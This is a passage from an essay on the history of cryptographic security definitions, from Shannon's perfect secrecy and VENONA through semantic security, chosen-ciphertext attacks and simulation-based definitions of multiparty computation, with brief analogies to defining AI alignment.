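c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂,

so the pad cancels and leaves the XOR of the two messages.

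Soviet diplomats and spies in the 1940s used a decimal version of the one-time pad. The US National Security Agency's *Cryptologic Almanac* describes in its overview of VENONA how they turned messages into numbers with a codebook and then added digits from the pad. Suppose two code groups, 2718 and 4159, are encrypted with the same pad digits, 6093. Adding each digit separately, without carrying, gives 8701 and 0142. Subtracting the second from the first in the same way gives 8669, which is also the difference between the original code groups. A codebreaker who correctly guesses one group can therefore work out the other.

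American codebreakers believed the system was unbreakable, so they made no serious effort to read this traffic until February 1943. But while the German army was advancing on Moscow, the company that made the KGB's pads had produced about 35,000 duplicate pages. The Soviets sent the copies to users far apart who, as Hatch (2022) notes, could not tell that anyone else had the same page.

In October 1943, Lieutenant Richard Hallock and his team found signs of reuse. A year later, the codebreakers realised that the messages included a group of pad digits in the clear, so two messages with the same group in the right position had used the same page. They still had to invent new statistical methods, because two uses of a page did not guarantee that they could recover the text. They also had to reconstruct the codebook, and Meredith Gardner did not begin to read messages until 1946.

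The project ran until 1980 and produced about 3,000 translations, many of them partial. According to Benson's *The Venona Story*, the codebreakers could read 49% of the KGB's New York messages to Moscow from 1944, but only 1.8% of those from 1942. Code changes and the amount of available traffic also affected how much they could read. They marked some gaps in the translations "unrecoverable", meaning that the Soviets had used the pad correctly there. Those passages met Shannon's condition, so nobody would ever be able to read them, and the codebreakers' decades of work on the system recovered none of them.

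### How much ciphertext a short key can survive

Most users couldn't deliver a pad as long as their messages, so they needed ciphers with short keys. Shannon asked how much ciphertext an attacker with unlimited time would need to find the one correct solution. He called this amount the unicity distance, which is approximately the entropy of the key divided by the redundancy per letter of plaintext.

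When all keys are equally likely, the entropy of the key in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. Simple substitution has 26! keys, or about 88.4 bits. A letter picked at random carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. A letter of English carries about 1.5 bits, by a common later estimate, because the surrounding text makes it partly predictable. The redundancy is the difference, about 3.2 bits per letter.

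To see why we divide one by the other, imagine decrypting N letters of ciphertext with every wrong key. Each result is roughly a random string of letters, and a random string of N letters reads as English with probability about 2^(−3.2N). The expected number of wrong keys that give plausible English is therefore about

2^(88.4 − 3.2N).

The expected number of wrong keys that fit the ciphertext falls to 1 when N = 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. At 20 letters the formula gives about 20 million wrong keys, though many of them produce the same text because they differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain. At 35 letters, the chance that any wrong key fits is less than one in ten million.

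Shannon said about 30 letters, but he mistakenly put the base-10 logarithm of 26! at about 20, and Diffie notes that it should be about 27. With the correct value and Shannon's own, lower estimate of redundancy, the simple formula gives about 38 letters. A more careful calculation later in his article, which allows for the fact that a short message uses only part of the key, gives 27, and he reported that in practice the solution becomes unique between 20 and 30 letters. The usual answer of 28 is close partly by luck, because it overstates both the redundancy of a short text and the amount of key the text uses, and the two errors roughly cancel.

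Users could increase the unicity distance by removing redundancy before encrypting, and Shannon suggested deleting the vowels. But a message encrypted with a short key usually exceeds the unicity distance within a sentence or two, and after that only the work needed to find the solution protects it.

### Practical secrecy and the work characteristic

Shannon called this second kind of protection practical secrecy. He measured it by the work characteristic W(N), the average work, in units such as man-hours, needed to find the key from N letters of ciphertext. A cipher has good practical secrecy if W(N) stays high for as many letters as users expect to send under one key.

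The number of keys is a poor guide to W(N). Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million keys a second would take trillions of years to search through the keys of a simple substitution. But if each test could rule out half the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough. Guessing one letter at a time and checking each guess against the frequencies of English roughly does this. Shannon therefore advised designers to use much of the key in encrypting each small piece of the message. He also recommended diffusion, which spreads the patterns of the language over long stretches of ciphertext, and confusion, which makes the relationship between the ciphertext's statistics and the key as complicated as possible.

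A designer has to make a cipher hard to break by every method, including those nobody has thought of, and Shannon observed that many ciphers built to resist all known attacks had fallen to new ones. He proposed two approaches. The designer could describe the enemy's possible methods in terms general enough to cover them all, or build the cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious. The second approach is close to what cryptographers now call a reduction. But Shannon admitted that he could not make these ideas precise enough to prove theorems about them.

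W(N) lacks several things a security definition needs, though its notation makes it look like one. Shannon had no mathematical model of work, so W(N) depended on what machines and methods the enemy had. A cryptanalyst could estimate the work a known attack required, but this gave only an upper limit on how hard the cipher was to break.

Shannon also counted only recovering the key as success, so a cipher that left the message unchanged would score very well. His measure was an average, which can hide weak keys. If 99 keys in 100 could be found within a minute and the last took a million years, the average would be about ten thousand years. Practical secrecy was a good goal, but nobody could use it to prove that a cipher was secure.

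### From 1949 to DES

By the mid-1970s, complexity theory had given cryptographers better tools for describing hard problems. Researchers had begun to classify problems by how the time to solve them grows with their size, and in 1971 Stephen Cook introduced NP-completeness. Diffie and Hellman could now distinguish a cipher that is secure against unlimited computing power from one that is secure only because breaking it would take too much computation. Banks and other businesses also wanted encryption, which had mostly been a government concern. But nobody had yet defined what an attacker with limited computing power must be unable to do.

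IBM's designers followed Shannon's advice closely in DES. The cipher puts each block through sixteen rounds that substitute small groups of bits and then rearrange them, which produces confusion and diffusion. But its key has only 56 bits. Dividing that by the redundancy of English, about 3.2 bits per letter, gives a unicity distance of about 18 letters. DES therefore could not provide perfect secrecy for ordinary messages, and its security depended entirely on how much work it took to break.

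The public argument over DES was mostly about how much work it would take to break. In 1977, Diffie and Hellman proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would try all 2⁵⁶ keys, about 7 × 10¹⁶, in 20 hours, and they estimated it would cost $20 million. The government's experts thought it would cost much more, but neither side could show that there was no cheaper attack.

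The US government adopted DES that year, though nobody had proved that it met any security definition. There is still no proof that its successor, AES, meets the later definition of block cipher security.

### Correct for the pad, silent about everything else

Rogaway dates the first security definitions to 1982, which is compatible with Shannon's definition of 1949 because the two dates apply to different ciphers. The one-time pad left the cycle of break and fix in 1949, since users could still misuse it but no longer had to wonder whether a new attack would defeat it. Ciphers with short keys, which is nearly all of them, had no usable definition of security for another generation. The knapsack cipher, RSA, DES and the Caesar cipher all lack perfect secrecy, so Shannon's definition couldn't help users decide which of them were safer.

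Shannon's work was still useful to people who couldn't use the one-time pad. His theorem showed that perfect secrecy was impossible with short keys, so designers could stop looking for it. In 1982, Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security, which keeps Shannon's idea that a ciphertext should add nothing to what an observer knows, but considers only observers with realistic computing power. It took 33 years to get from his definition to theirs, even though he already had the intuition.

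Alignment researchers could therefore find a correct definition of their goal and still have no way to judge the systems developers deploy. Hutter's AIXI is an extreme case because it needs unlimited computing power. A proof that some version of it was aligned might clarify what alignment means, but would not by itself show that any system people can build is aligned. Cryptographers were better off in this respect, since anyone willing to carry enough key could use the one-time pad, the cipher Shannon's theorem was about.

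## Semantic security and the definitions that followed it

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Robert Floyd asked whether two people who don't trust each other could play a fair game of poker over the telephone. In *Mental Poker*, Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979) proved that a fair deal is impossible if the players have unlimited computing power, and described an encryption protocol for dealing fairly when it is limited.

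The proof assumes that the players have unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice and Bob each get one card from a deck of three. The messages they exchange must allow at least two possible cards for Alice, or Bob could work out which one she has. But the messages can't allow all three, because then Bob couldn't be sure that his own card was different from hers. So Alice has exactly two possible cards and, by the same argument, so does Bob. Two pairs from a deck of three must overlap, so in some deals both players get the same card.

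The protocol avoids this result by relying on the players' limited computing power. It needs a cipher whose layers can be removed in any order. Bob encrypts every card with his key, shuffles them and sends them to Alice. She picks five and returns them to Bob, who decrypts them to get his hand. She picks five more, adds a layer of encryption with her own key, and sends them to Bob. He removes his layer and sends them back, and she removes hers to get her hand.

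"Mental Poker" suggested encrypting each card by raising its number to a secret power K modulo a large prime p. It required that nobody be able to find the key from a card and its encryption, or find two keys that encrypt different cards to the same value. The paper called its protocol "correct & complete".

In 1981 Richard Lipton (who later wrote the 2010 essay on definitions) pointed out that this cipher leaks information. For example, with p = 11 and a deck of four cards, the key can't share a factor with p − 1 = 10, so it must be 3, 7 or 9, apart from 1, which changes nothing.

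| Card | Number | Key 3 | Key 7 | Key 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Queen | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| King | 4 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Ace | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. (For example, 4² = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.) Three of the cards have numbers that are squares, and they stay squares under every key because if x = a², then xᴷ = (aᴷ)². The jack's number is not a square, and neither is any encryption of it, because decryption also raises to a power and would turn a square into another square. Anyone can test for a square modulo a prime p by raising the number to the power (p − 1)/2, which gives 1 for squares and p − 1 for the rest. Alice can therefore tell that an 8 is the jack without knowing Bob's key.

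With a full deck and a large prime, about half the cards would be squares, so each encrypted card reveals one bit. According to lecture slides from Purdue University (2005), if the high cards happen to be mostly squares, the dealer can keep them.

The players could fix this by using only squares to represent cards. But Coppersmith, in *Cheating at Mental Poker*, found that similar leaks appear when p − 1 has other small prime factors. For instance, if 3 divides p − 1, the cipher also preserves whether a number is a cube.

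Shamir and colleagues had stated the goal of the game well, that each player should have no information about the other's hand, but they required too little of the cipher. Alice can learn something about every card without finding Bob's key or decrypting most of the cards.

### What the ciphertext should not add

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali took up this problem as graduate students at Berkeley. Goldwasser told *Communications of the ACM* that the turning point for her was Manuel Blum's course on computational number theory, which he ended by asking how to toss a coin over the telephone. In Microsoft's *Chat with Shafi Goldwasser*, she recalled that they found their method of encrypting bits while designing a better protocol for mental poker.

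RSA and related systems use trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) compared encrypting with such a function to covering your face with a handkerchief. Your mother will still recognise you, and strangers can see your height and hair colour. Similarly, a function that is hard to reverse for random numbers might be easy to reverse for English sentences, and even when it is hard to reverse, its output might reveal part of the message.

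Hiding a single bit this way is difficult. A sender could put the bit at an agreed position in a long random number and encrypt the whole number, but an eavesdropper may be able to read some positions easily. For example, cryptographers believe that, for suitable g and p, it is hard to find x from gˣ mod p. But the last bit of x is 0 exactly when gˣ is a square modulo p, which anyone can test.

The 1982 paper calls a scheme secure if the ciphertext doesn't noticeably help an adversary guess any easily computed yes-or-no property of the message. Its proof that its own scheme hid all such properties covered only messages that were equally likely. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) removed the restrictions on properties and on message probabilities, and gave the definition of semantic security that cryptographers know today.

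Let f be any function of the message, even one that no computer could calculate. Without the ciphertext, the adversary's best strategy is to name the likeliest value of f(M), which is right with probability

p* = maxᵥ P(f(M) = v).

A scheme is semantically secure if, for every function f and every distribution of messages, no efficient adversary who has the public key and the ciphertext of a message M can guess f(M) with a noticeably higher probability than would be possible without the ciphertext.

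Suppose a broker's messages are BUY 60% of the time, SELL 30% and HOLD 10%. Someone who always guesses that a message is an order to trade is right 90% of the time. If the broker uses a semantically secure scheme, an eavesdropper who intercepts the ciphertext can do only negligibly better. Semantic security adapts Shannon's perfect secrecy to observers with realistic computing power.

### The game with two messages

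To prove semantic security directly, a designer would have to consider every function and every distribution of messages. The 1984 paper avoided this with a second definition, now usually called indistinguishability. The adversary sees the public key and chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. It then receives an encryption of one of them, picked by coin toss, and guesses which one it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary guesses correctly with probability noticeably above ½. *Psst—It's The Definition* (2013), a blog post celebrating the two authors' Turing Award, describes this version as usually much easier to prove for a new scheme.

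The definition also catches problems that have little to do with ciphers. Albrecht gives the example of a program that compresses each message and then encrypts it securely. An adversary can choose two messages, one made of a thousand copies of the letter A and the other of a thousand random letters. The first compresses to almost nothing, so the length of the ciphertext reveals which message was encrypted.

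A scheme that fails one of the two definitions generally fails the other. Suppose an adversary can win the game with m₀ and m₁, and a sender picks between those two messages by coin toss. Let f be which one the sender picked. Without the ciphertext, a guess at f is right half the time. The adversary does better with the ciphertext, so the scheme isn't semantically secure.

If an adversary can guess f(m) from the ciphertext noticeably better than it could blindly, its answers must depend on which message was encrypted. Otherwise it could do no better than always naming the most likely value. So for some pair of messages, it gives some answer v noticeably more often for one than for the other. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, so we can find such a pair by encrypting random messages many times and counting the adversary's answers. We then enter that pair in the game and guess according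 to whether the adversary answers v. We never need to compute f, which is why the definition can include functions that nobody can compute.

The 1984 paper proves that indistinguishability implies semantic security, but it doesn't prove the converse, which is false as the paper words the definitions. Its version of semantic security fixes the distribution of messages before the public key exists, whereas the adversary in the indistinguishability game picks its messages after seeing the key. Rogaway and *Psst—It's The Definition* both nevertheless credit Goldwasser and Micali with proving the two definitions equivalent.

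A secure scheme can be changed to leave a message unencrypted if the message equals the public key. A sender who chooses messages independently of the key would almost never send that one, so the changed scheme is still semantically secure. But an adversary in the game can choose the public key as one of its two messages and win.

In 1988 Micali, Charles Rackoff and Robert Sloan published a proof that suitably adjusted versions of both definitions are equivalent to each other and to a third definition by Andrew Yao. They took this as evidence that the field had found the right formalisation, which is one of the two kinds of evidence Lipton later described.

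Both definitions require public-key encryption to be randomised. Otherwise the adversary could encrypt m₀ and m₁ itself and compare the results with the ciphertext it was given, as it can with plain RSA.

### Encrypting one bit with N = 77

Goldwasser and Micali also gave a scheme that meets their definitions, under an assumption about squares. The receiver picks two primes, here 7 and 11, and publishes their product N = 77 and a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and we have already seen the squares modulo 11, so y = 6 qualifies.

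To encrypt a bit b, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with N and computes

c = yᵇ r² mod N.

With r = 2, the bit 0 encrypts to 4 and the bit 1 encrypts to 6 × 4 = 24. With r = 3, they encrypt to 9 and 54. Each bit has 15 possible ciphertexts.

A number is a square modulo 77 only if it is a square modulo both 7 and 11. The receiver knows the primes, so she can check. Dividing 24 by 7 leaves 3, which isn't a square modulo 7, so the bit is 1. Dividing 4 by 7 leaves 4, which is a square, so the bit is 0.

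An eavesdropper who doesn't know the primes can still calculate a number's Jacobi symbol, which is −1 if the number is a square modulo exactly one of the primes and +1 if it is a square modulo both or neither. The receiver picks a y that is a non-square modulo both, so that every ciphertext has a Jacobi symbol of +1 and the eavesdropper learns nothing from calculating it.

Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, when the primes are large, no efficient method can tell squares from non-squares among the numbers with symbol +1, except perhaps for a negligible fraction of the possible N. Gauss discussed the problem in 1801, long before cryptographers took it up. Anyone who can factor N can solve it, but nobody has shown that solving it requires factoring.

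### From an eavesdropper to a test for squares

The security proof shows how to turn a successful eavesdropper into a method of recognising squares. Suppose an eavesdropping program outputs 1 for 60% of the encryptions of 0000 and for 30% of the encryptions of 1011. We can get from the first message to the second by changing one bit at a time:

0000 → 1000 → 1010 → 1011.

The frequency falls by 30 percentage points over three steps, so at least one step lowers it by at least 10 points. We can find that step by encrypting each of the four messages many times and measuring the frequency for each.

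Say it is the second step, where only the third bit changes. Given a number x that might be a square, we encrypt the other three bits normally and use x as the ciphertext for the third. If x is a square, this is an encryption of 1000, and otherwise it is an encryption of 1010. We can therefore learn something from the program's output about whether x is a square, though perhaps not much.

The last step turns a slight advantage into near certainty. Suppose we have a box that outputs "square" for 60% of squares and 58% of non-squares, so it is right only 51% of the time. To test x, we multiply it by each of a million random squares and put the results into the box. If x is a square, the results are random squares. If it isn't, they are random non-squares that still have symbol +1. We also put in a million squares made by squaring random numbers, to measure how often the box outputs "square"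 for known squares. If the two frequencies agree to within one percentage point, we conclude that x is a square. The chance of an error is less than one in a billion.

So an eavesdropper with even a small advantage would give us a reliable test for squares, but the quadratic residuosity assumption is that no efficient test exists. The proof also had to show that publishing y doesn't make the problem easier. It covers every efficient way of eavesdropping, including those nobody has thought of. Shannon had wanted this for practical secrecy but couldn't achieve it.

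### Theorists, engineers and a Turing Award

Theorists took up this work quickly. "Probabilistic Encryption," published in 1984, lists several other researchers who had used squares modulo N for tasks such as generating random bits and authenticating messages. Yao had also shown that any one-to-one trapdoor function could replace the quadratic residuosity problem, so the approach didn't depend on a single assumption.

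Engineers had less reason to be impressed, because the scheme turns each bit of the message into a number as long as N. With a 2,048-bit N, a 1,000-character page becomes about two megabytes. Rogaway says practitioners did silently absorb the idea that public-key encryption should be randomised. They could add randomness to RSA without adopting the scheme or the proof.

The Association for Computing Machinery gave Goldwasser and Micali its 2012 Turing Award. The citation, which Albrecht reproduces, praises "transformative work that laid the complexity-theoretic foundations for the science of cryptography". Communications of the ACM's *Proofs Probable* went further and wrote that cryptographers hadn't defined what they were doing until these two published in 1983. (Sources disagree about the year. The authors wrote a technical memorandum in December 1981, presented the conference paper in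 1982 and published the journal version in 1984.)

These tributes came thirty years later, after the approach had succeeded, so they are weak evidence of what people thought of it at the time. The early papers that built on it are better evidence, but only of what theorists thought.

### An attacker who does more than listen

Semantic security protects against an adversary who listens, but not against one who alters messages. For example, if the encrypted bit is a vote, with 1 for yes, an attacker might intercept the ciphertext 24. He multiplies it by the public number 6 to get 144, which is 67 modulo 77, and sends that on. Dividing 67 by 7 leaves 4, a square, so the receiver reads a 0. The attacker has reversed the vote without learning what it was. The receiver can't detect this, because an honest sender encrypting a 0 with r = 12 would also produce 67.

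Cryptographers call such a scheme malleable. This does not contradict the security proof, because the attacker learned nothing about the message. Goldwasser and Micali had also noticed that anyone can multiply a ciphertext by a random square to get a fresh encryption of the same bit. They mentioned this as a useful feature, and Micali, Michael Luby and Charles Rackoff had already used it in a protocol for exchanging secret bits fairly.

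Being able to change a ciphertext without changing the bit it hides becomes a weakness if the attacker can get other ciphertexts decrypted, perhaps because he can see how the receiver reacts to them. To learn which bit 24 hides, he multiplies it by 3² to get 216, reduces that modulo 77 to 62, and submits 62. The receiver decrypts it to 1, so 24 hides a 1 as well. Refusing to decrypt 24 itself would not have stopped the attack.

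Michael Rabin's variant of RSA is even more fragile. It encrypts a message by squaring it modulo N, and Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt a reasonable share of all ciphertexts could factor N. They would square a random number modulo N and decrypt the result to get a square root. About half the time, that root is neither the original number nor its negative modulo N, and the difference between the root and the original number then shares a factor with N.

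But the argument that Rabin's scheme is secure against eavesdroppers also shows how to steal the key from a receiver who decrypts numbers the attacker chooses. With N = 77, the attacker picks 9, squares it to get 81, and submits the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 4. If the receiver decrypts this to 2, the attacker calculates 9 − 2 = 7, which is one of the secret primes.

Goldwasser and Micali knew that their definition of semantic security covered only eavesdropping. "Probabilistic Encryption" (1984) described eavesdropping as the most obvious attack but not the only one, and pointed to their work with Po Tong on adversaries who take part in the system as users.

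### Definitions against chosen-ciphertext attack

Moni Naor and Moti Yung (1990) defined security against an adversary who can have any ciphertexts decrypted, but only before receiving the one to be attacked. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack, after an intruder who uses somebody's computer while its owner is at lunch.

Their scheme encrypts each message twice, under two different keys, and attaches a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. (A zero-knowledge proof convinces the reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.) The receiver rejects anything without a valid proof. She can decrypt with either key. The security argument relies on this, because the reduction answers the adversary's requests with one key while using the adversary to attack the encryption under the other.

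Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon (1991) let the adversary keep requesting decryptions after it has seen its target ciphertext. The adversary still names two messages and guesses which one was encrypted, but both before and after it receives the target, it can have any other ciphertext decrypted. The Goldwasser-Micali scheme fails this test because the adversary can submit 62 in place of 24, and both encrypt the same bit. Rackoff and Simon's own scheme met the definition, but it required senders as well as receivers to have keys.

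Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor (1991) defined security against tampering. They called a scheme non-malleable if an adversary who sees a ciphertext can't produce a different one whose message is meaningfully related to the original message. In one of their examples, a builder wants to undercut a rival's encrypted bid without knowing what it is. They also constructed a scheme that was secure against Rackoff and Simon's stronger attack and did not require senders to have keys.

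In 1998 Mihir Bellare, Anand Desai, David Pointcheval and Rogaway proved that non-malleability and indistinguishability are equivalent against this stronger attack, so two approaches had again led cryptographers to the same notion of security. The two definitions are not equivalent against an attacker who only listens, as the reversed vote shows.

These repairs mostly changed what the adversary may do. Its task in the game, to tell which of two messages a ciphertext encrypts, was the same in 1991 as in 1984. Villa and colleagues do nearly the opposite for language models, since they can list the attacker's powers but leave open what counts as winning.

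The early schemes relied on general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs and were far too slow to deploy. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway proposed OAEP, an efficient way to pad messages before encrypting them with RSA. Its proof treats certain public functions as if they were perfectly random. In 1998 Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published the first practical scheme whose proof did not need that idealisation. In 2001 Shoup found a gap in the proof for OAEP, but others soon showed that OAEP was still secure with RSA. Experts had made a mistake despite having a good definition, but the definition made it possible to find and repair the mistake without waiting for an attack.

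### Bleichenbacher's million questions

Most software in the 1990s used a simpler padding for RSA, from the PKCS #1 standard. The sender put two fixed bytes, 0 and 2, in front of the message, followed by random non-zero bytes and another 0. The random bytes made the encryption random, as Goldwasser and Micali's work required, but nobody had proved that the scheme could withstand a chosen-ciphertext attack.

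In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher published an attack on SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic. In SSL, a browser used RSA to send the server a secret for the session. Some servers sent back a particular error message if the decrypted padding was wrong. An attacker who had recorded a session could therefore submit his own ciphertexts and learn whether each one's decryption began with the bytes 0 and 2.

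RSA is malleable too. With N = 77 and the public exponent 7, the number 5 encrypts to 47 and 3 encrypts to 31. Multiplying the two ciphertexts gives 1,457, which is 71 mod 77, the encryption of 5 × 3 = 15. So an attacker who has the encryption of an unknown m can make an encryption of m × s mod N for any s they choose.

A smaller version of the padding shows how the attacker uses this. Let N = 1,003, and suppose the server accepts only numbers from 200 to 299. The recorded message was valid, so m is in that range. The attacker tries s = 5, and the server accepts, so 5m divided by N also leaves a remainder from 200 to 299. That is true only if m is between 241 and 260. He then tries s = 9, and the server accepts again, which narrows m to between 246 and 256. With a real key, only one random ciphertext in tens of thousands decrypts to a message that begins with the right two bytes, but each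 acceptance narrows the range. Bleichenbacher estimated that about a million queries would be enough to recover the session's secret.

The 1991 definitions assume an adversary with unrestricted access to decryption, which covers any partial leak as well. SSL servers returned only one bit about each message, and that was enough for an attack. The definitions might have looked excessive, since no sensible server decrypts whatever a stranger sends and returns the result, but designers who had insisted on them would have been protected without foreseeing the attack.

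RSA Laboratories added OAEP to its standard later that year. But the designers of TLS, the successor to SSL, kept the old padding so that existing software would still work. They told implementers to make servers respond the same way whether the padding was right or wrong, which was hard to do perfectly. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that variants of Bleichenbacher's attack still worked against several major websites, including Facebook and PayPal. TLS dropped RSA encryption the following year.

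## The long dispute over defining secure multiparty computation

Encryption protects a message from outsiders, but the players in mental poker also need protection from one another. Andrew Yao posed a simpler problem of this kind in 1982, in which two millionaires want to learn which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. *The Round Complexity of Secure Protocols* (Rogaway, 1991) lists several similar problems. In one, voters hold an election over a computer network and reveal only the tally. In another, graduate students have to pair off into shared offices as happily as possible without making public how much they like each other.

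Yao recognised a general problem behind these cases. Each of n parties has a private input xᵢ, and together they want to compute

y = f(x₁, …, xₙ)

without revealing more about the inputs than y itself reveals. For the millionaires, f returns the name of the richer one. Cryptographers call this secure multiparty computation. It would be easy if everyone trusted the same person, because they could give her their inputs in private and she could announce y. The aim is to get the same result without her.

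### Protocols for every function

In 1986 Yao proposed a protocol that lets two parties compute any function this way, assuming that factoring is hard. A year later Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published *How to Play Any Mental Game*, which gave a protocol for any number of parties that works as long as fewer than half of them cheat. It also relied on the assumption that certain problems are hard to solve. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Wigderson, and independently David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård, published protocols that don't need such an assumption. These withstand cheaters with unlimited computing power if every pair of parties has a private channel and fewer than a third of the parties cheat.

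The 1988 approach is easiest to see with addition. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol want to add their secret numbers, 3, 5 and 2, working modulo 11. Each picks a line that has a random slope and equals their own number at x = 0. They then give Alice the value of each line at x = 1, Bob the value at x = 2 and Carol the value at x = 3.

| Secret | Line | Alice gets | Bob gets | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
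| Alice's 3 | 3 + 4x | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Bob's 5 | 5 + 9x | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Carol's 2 | 2 + 6x | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Sum | 10 + 8x | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Bob has one point on Alice's line. For every number she might have hidden, exactly one slope produces that point, so he learns nothing about her number, just as an eavesdropper learns nothing from a message encrypted with a one-time pad. Each person adds up a column and announces the sum. The sums 7, 4 and 1 fall by 3 at each step, so the value at x = 0 is 10, which is the total.

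Multiplication takes more work, because the product of two lines is a parabola and the parties need another round of sharing to get back to a line. Once they can add and multiply, they can compute any function, since a circuit needs only AND, which is multiplication of bits, and NOT, which is 1 − x. Cheaters may announce false sums or hand out points that don't lie on a line. The protocol of Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson uses error-correcting codes to find and repair the false values, which works only if few enough values are false.

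### Why privacy and correctness were not enough

These protocols were remarkable, but nobody had defined precisely what they achieved. Rogaway complained that the field had "no rigorously specified and generally accepted definitions", so that "beautiful notions and protocols" stood on "rather murky foundations". In *Foundations of Secure Interactive Computing*, presented the same year, Beaver blamed the shortage of proofs mainly on the shortage of good definitions. Nearly a decade later, Canetti (2000) wrote in *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* that the first papers had given "only an intuitive exposition" of security. He thought researchers had made great advances in building protocols but had been slower to understand what made them secure.

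The natural first attempt at a definition is to list the properties a protocol should have. It should be private, so nobody learns more than the result reveals, and correct, so the result is right. Even correctness needs a careful definition, because no protocol can stop a millionaire from lying about his wealth. The result can be correct only for the inputs the parties chose to use, so the definition has to identify those inputs.

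A protocol can also be private and correct but still insecure. In Canetti's example, two parties want to compute the XOR of one bit each. Alice sends Bob her bit, and Bob announces the result. If Bob wants the result to be 0, he announces 0 and claims that his bit was the same as hers. The protocol is private, because each party could work out the other's bit from the result and their own bit anyway. The result is also correct for the bit Bob claims to have had. But if they were using the protocol to toss a coin, Bob would have chosen the outcome.

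A sealed-bid auction has the same weakness if bidders encrypt their bids one bit at a time with the Goldwasser-Micali scheme. Say Alice bids $200, which is 11001000 in binary. Bob copies her eight ciphertexts and multiplies each by a random square to hide the copying. He then replaces the last one with an encryption of 1. If her bid was even, as round numbers usually are, he has bid one dollar more. Bob doesn't learn her bid until the auctioneer announces his winning price, and the auctioneer names the right winner for the bids received.

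The list therefore needs a third property, that cheaters choose their inputs independently of everyone else's. Beaver pointed out that independence is hard to define when the adversary has limited computing power, because a party can copy an encryption that someone else has broadcast and use it as its own input.

Fairness is another property that a definition might require. When two parties take turns communicating, one may learn the result first and then stop sending messages, leaving the other without it. Yao raised this problem in 1986. But when half or more of the parties may cheat, complete fairness is impossible for some functions. Richard Cleve proved that, for a coin toss, the parties can get closer to complete fairness only by exchanging more messages. Anyone who includes fairness in the definition must also decide how much of it to require.

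Beaver warned that treating the properties separately led to a "perhaps endless list of definitions". Researchers had been fixing schemes after each break, and they now fixed definitions the same way, adding a property when somebody noticed an attack that the old list allowed. They had no way to tell whether the new list was complete.

### Comparing a protocol with a trusted party

The solution was to define security by comparison with the person whom everyone trusts. A definition can describe what would happen if she existed and require the real protocol to be just as good. This idea goes back to the 1987 paper by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, though it took others years to make it precise.

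In the ideal process, all parties hand their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party, which computes f and gives each of them its output. An adversary that controls some of the parties learns only their inputs and outputs, and can influence the process only by replacing their inputs before handing them over.

In the real process there is no trusted party. The parties run a protocol π, and an adversary A controls some of them and can make them send any messages it likes. Write REAL(π, A, x) for the joint distribution of the honest parties' outputs and the adversary's output when the inputs are x. Write IDEAL(f, S, x) for the same thing in the ideal process with an adversary S. The protocol is secure if for every A there is an S such that, for all inputs x,

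REAL(π, A, x) ≈ IDEAL(f, S, x).

The symbol ≈ usually means that no efficient distinguisher gets more than a negligible advantage in telling the two sides apart. S is called the simulator, and a definition of this kind is called simulation-based.

The single condition covers most of the list. A can output everything it saw during the protocol, so S must be able to produce something similar from the little it sees in the ideal process. This gives privacy. The honest parties' outputs must match those in the ideal process, which gives correctness. And S has to submit the cheaters' inputs before it learns anything about the honest parties' inputs, which gives independence.

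In the XOR example, the cheating Bob can make the result 0 every time. S has to give the trusted party a bit for Bob without knowing Alice's. If S gives 0 with probability p, the result is 0 with probability p when Alice's bit is 0 and with probability 1 − p when her bit is 1. Those probabilities can't both be close to 1, so no S matches the attack and the protocol is insecure. In the auction, S can't reliably bid one dollar more than Alice because it has to bid without knowing her bid.

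The condition also has to compare the outputs jointly. Suppose f gives Alice a random bit and gives Bob nothing. In a bad protocol, Alice tosses a coin, keeps the result and sends it to Bob. Her output is a random bit, as it should be. Bob sees only a random bit, which S could produce by tossing its own coin. Both match the ideal process when we check them separately. But in the real protocol Bob's bit always equals Alice's, whereas S's coin matches hers only half the time. Canetti noted that random functions cause problems even when the adversary only listens.

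Cryptographers could stop listing properties because they could describe exactly what the trusted party should do. In an election, for example, it adds up the votes. Alignment researchers could similarly try to compare an AI system with an ideal one, but they would first have to specify what the ideal one does.

### Four versions of the definition

Researchers who agreed on the comparison with a trusted party still disagreed about how to define it. Goldwasser and Leonid Levin (1990) defined "legal" behaviour for an adversary, which amounts to what it could do in the ideal process, though they didn't mention that process explicitly. They called a protocol robust if a legal adversary could imitate any other adversary, and secure if it was robust and also computed the right result against legal adversaries. They were particularly interested in how fair a protocol could be when most of the parties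 cheat.

Micali and Rogaway (1991) gave a stricter definition. It required the messages sent by a particular round of the protocol to fix every party's input. The simulator learned the cheaters' outputs only after that round. It also had to work in a single pass, without rerunning the adversary from an earlier point. Rogaway described the work as nearly two years in the making, and wrote that such a definition can fail by admitting bad protocols, excluding good ones, lacking properties that anyone would expect, or being too complicated to understand.

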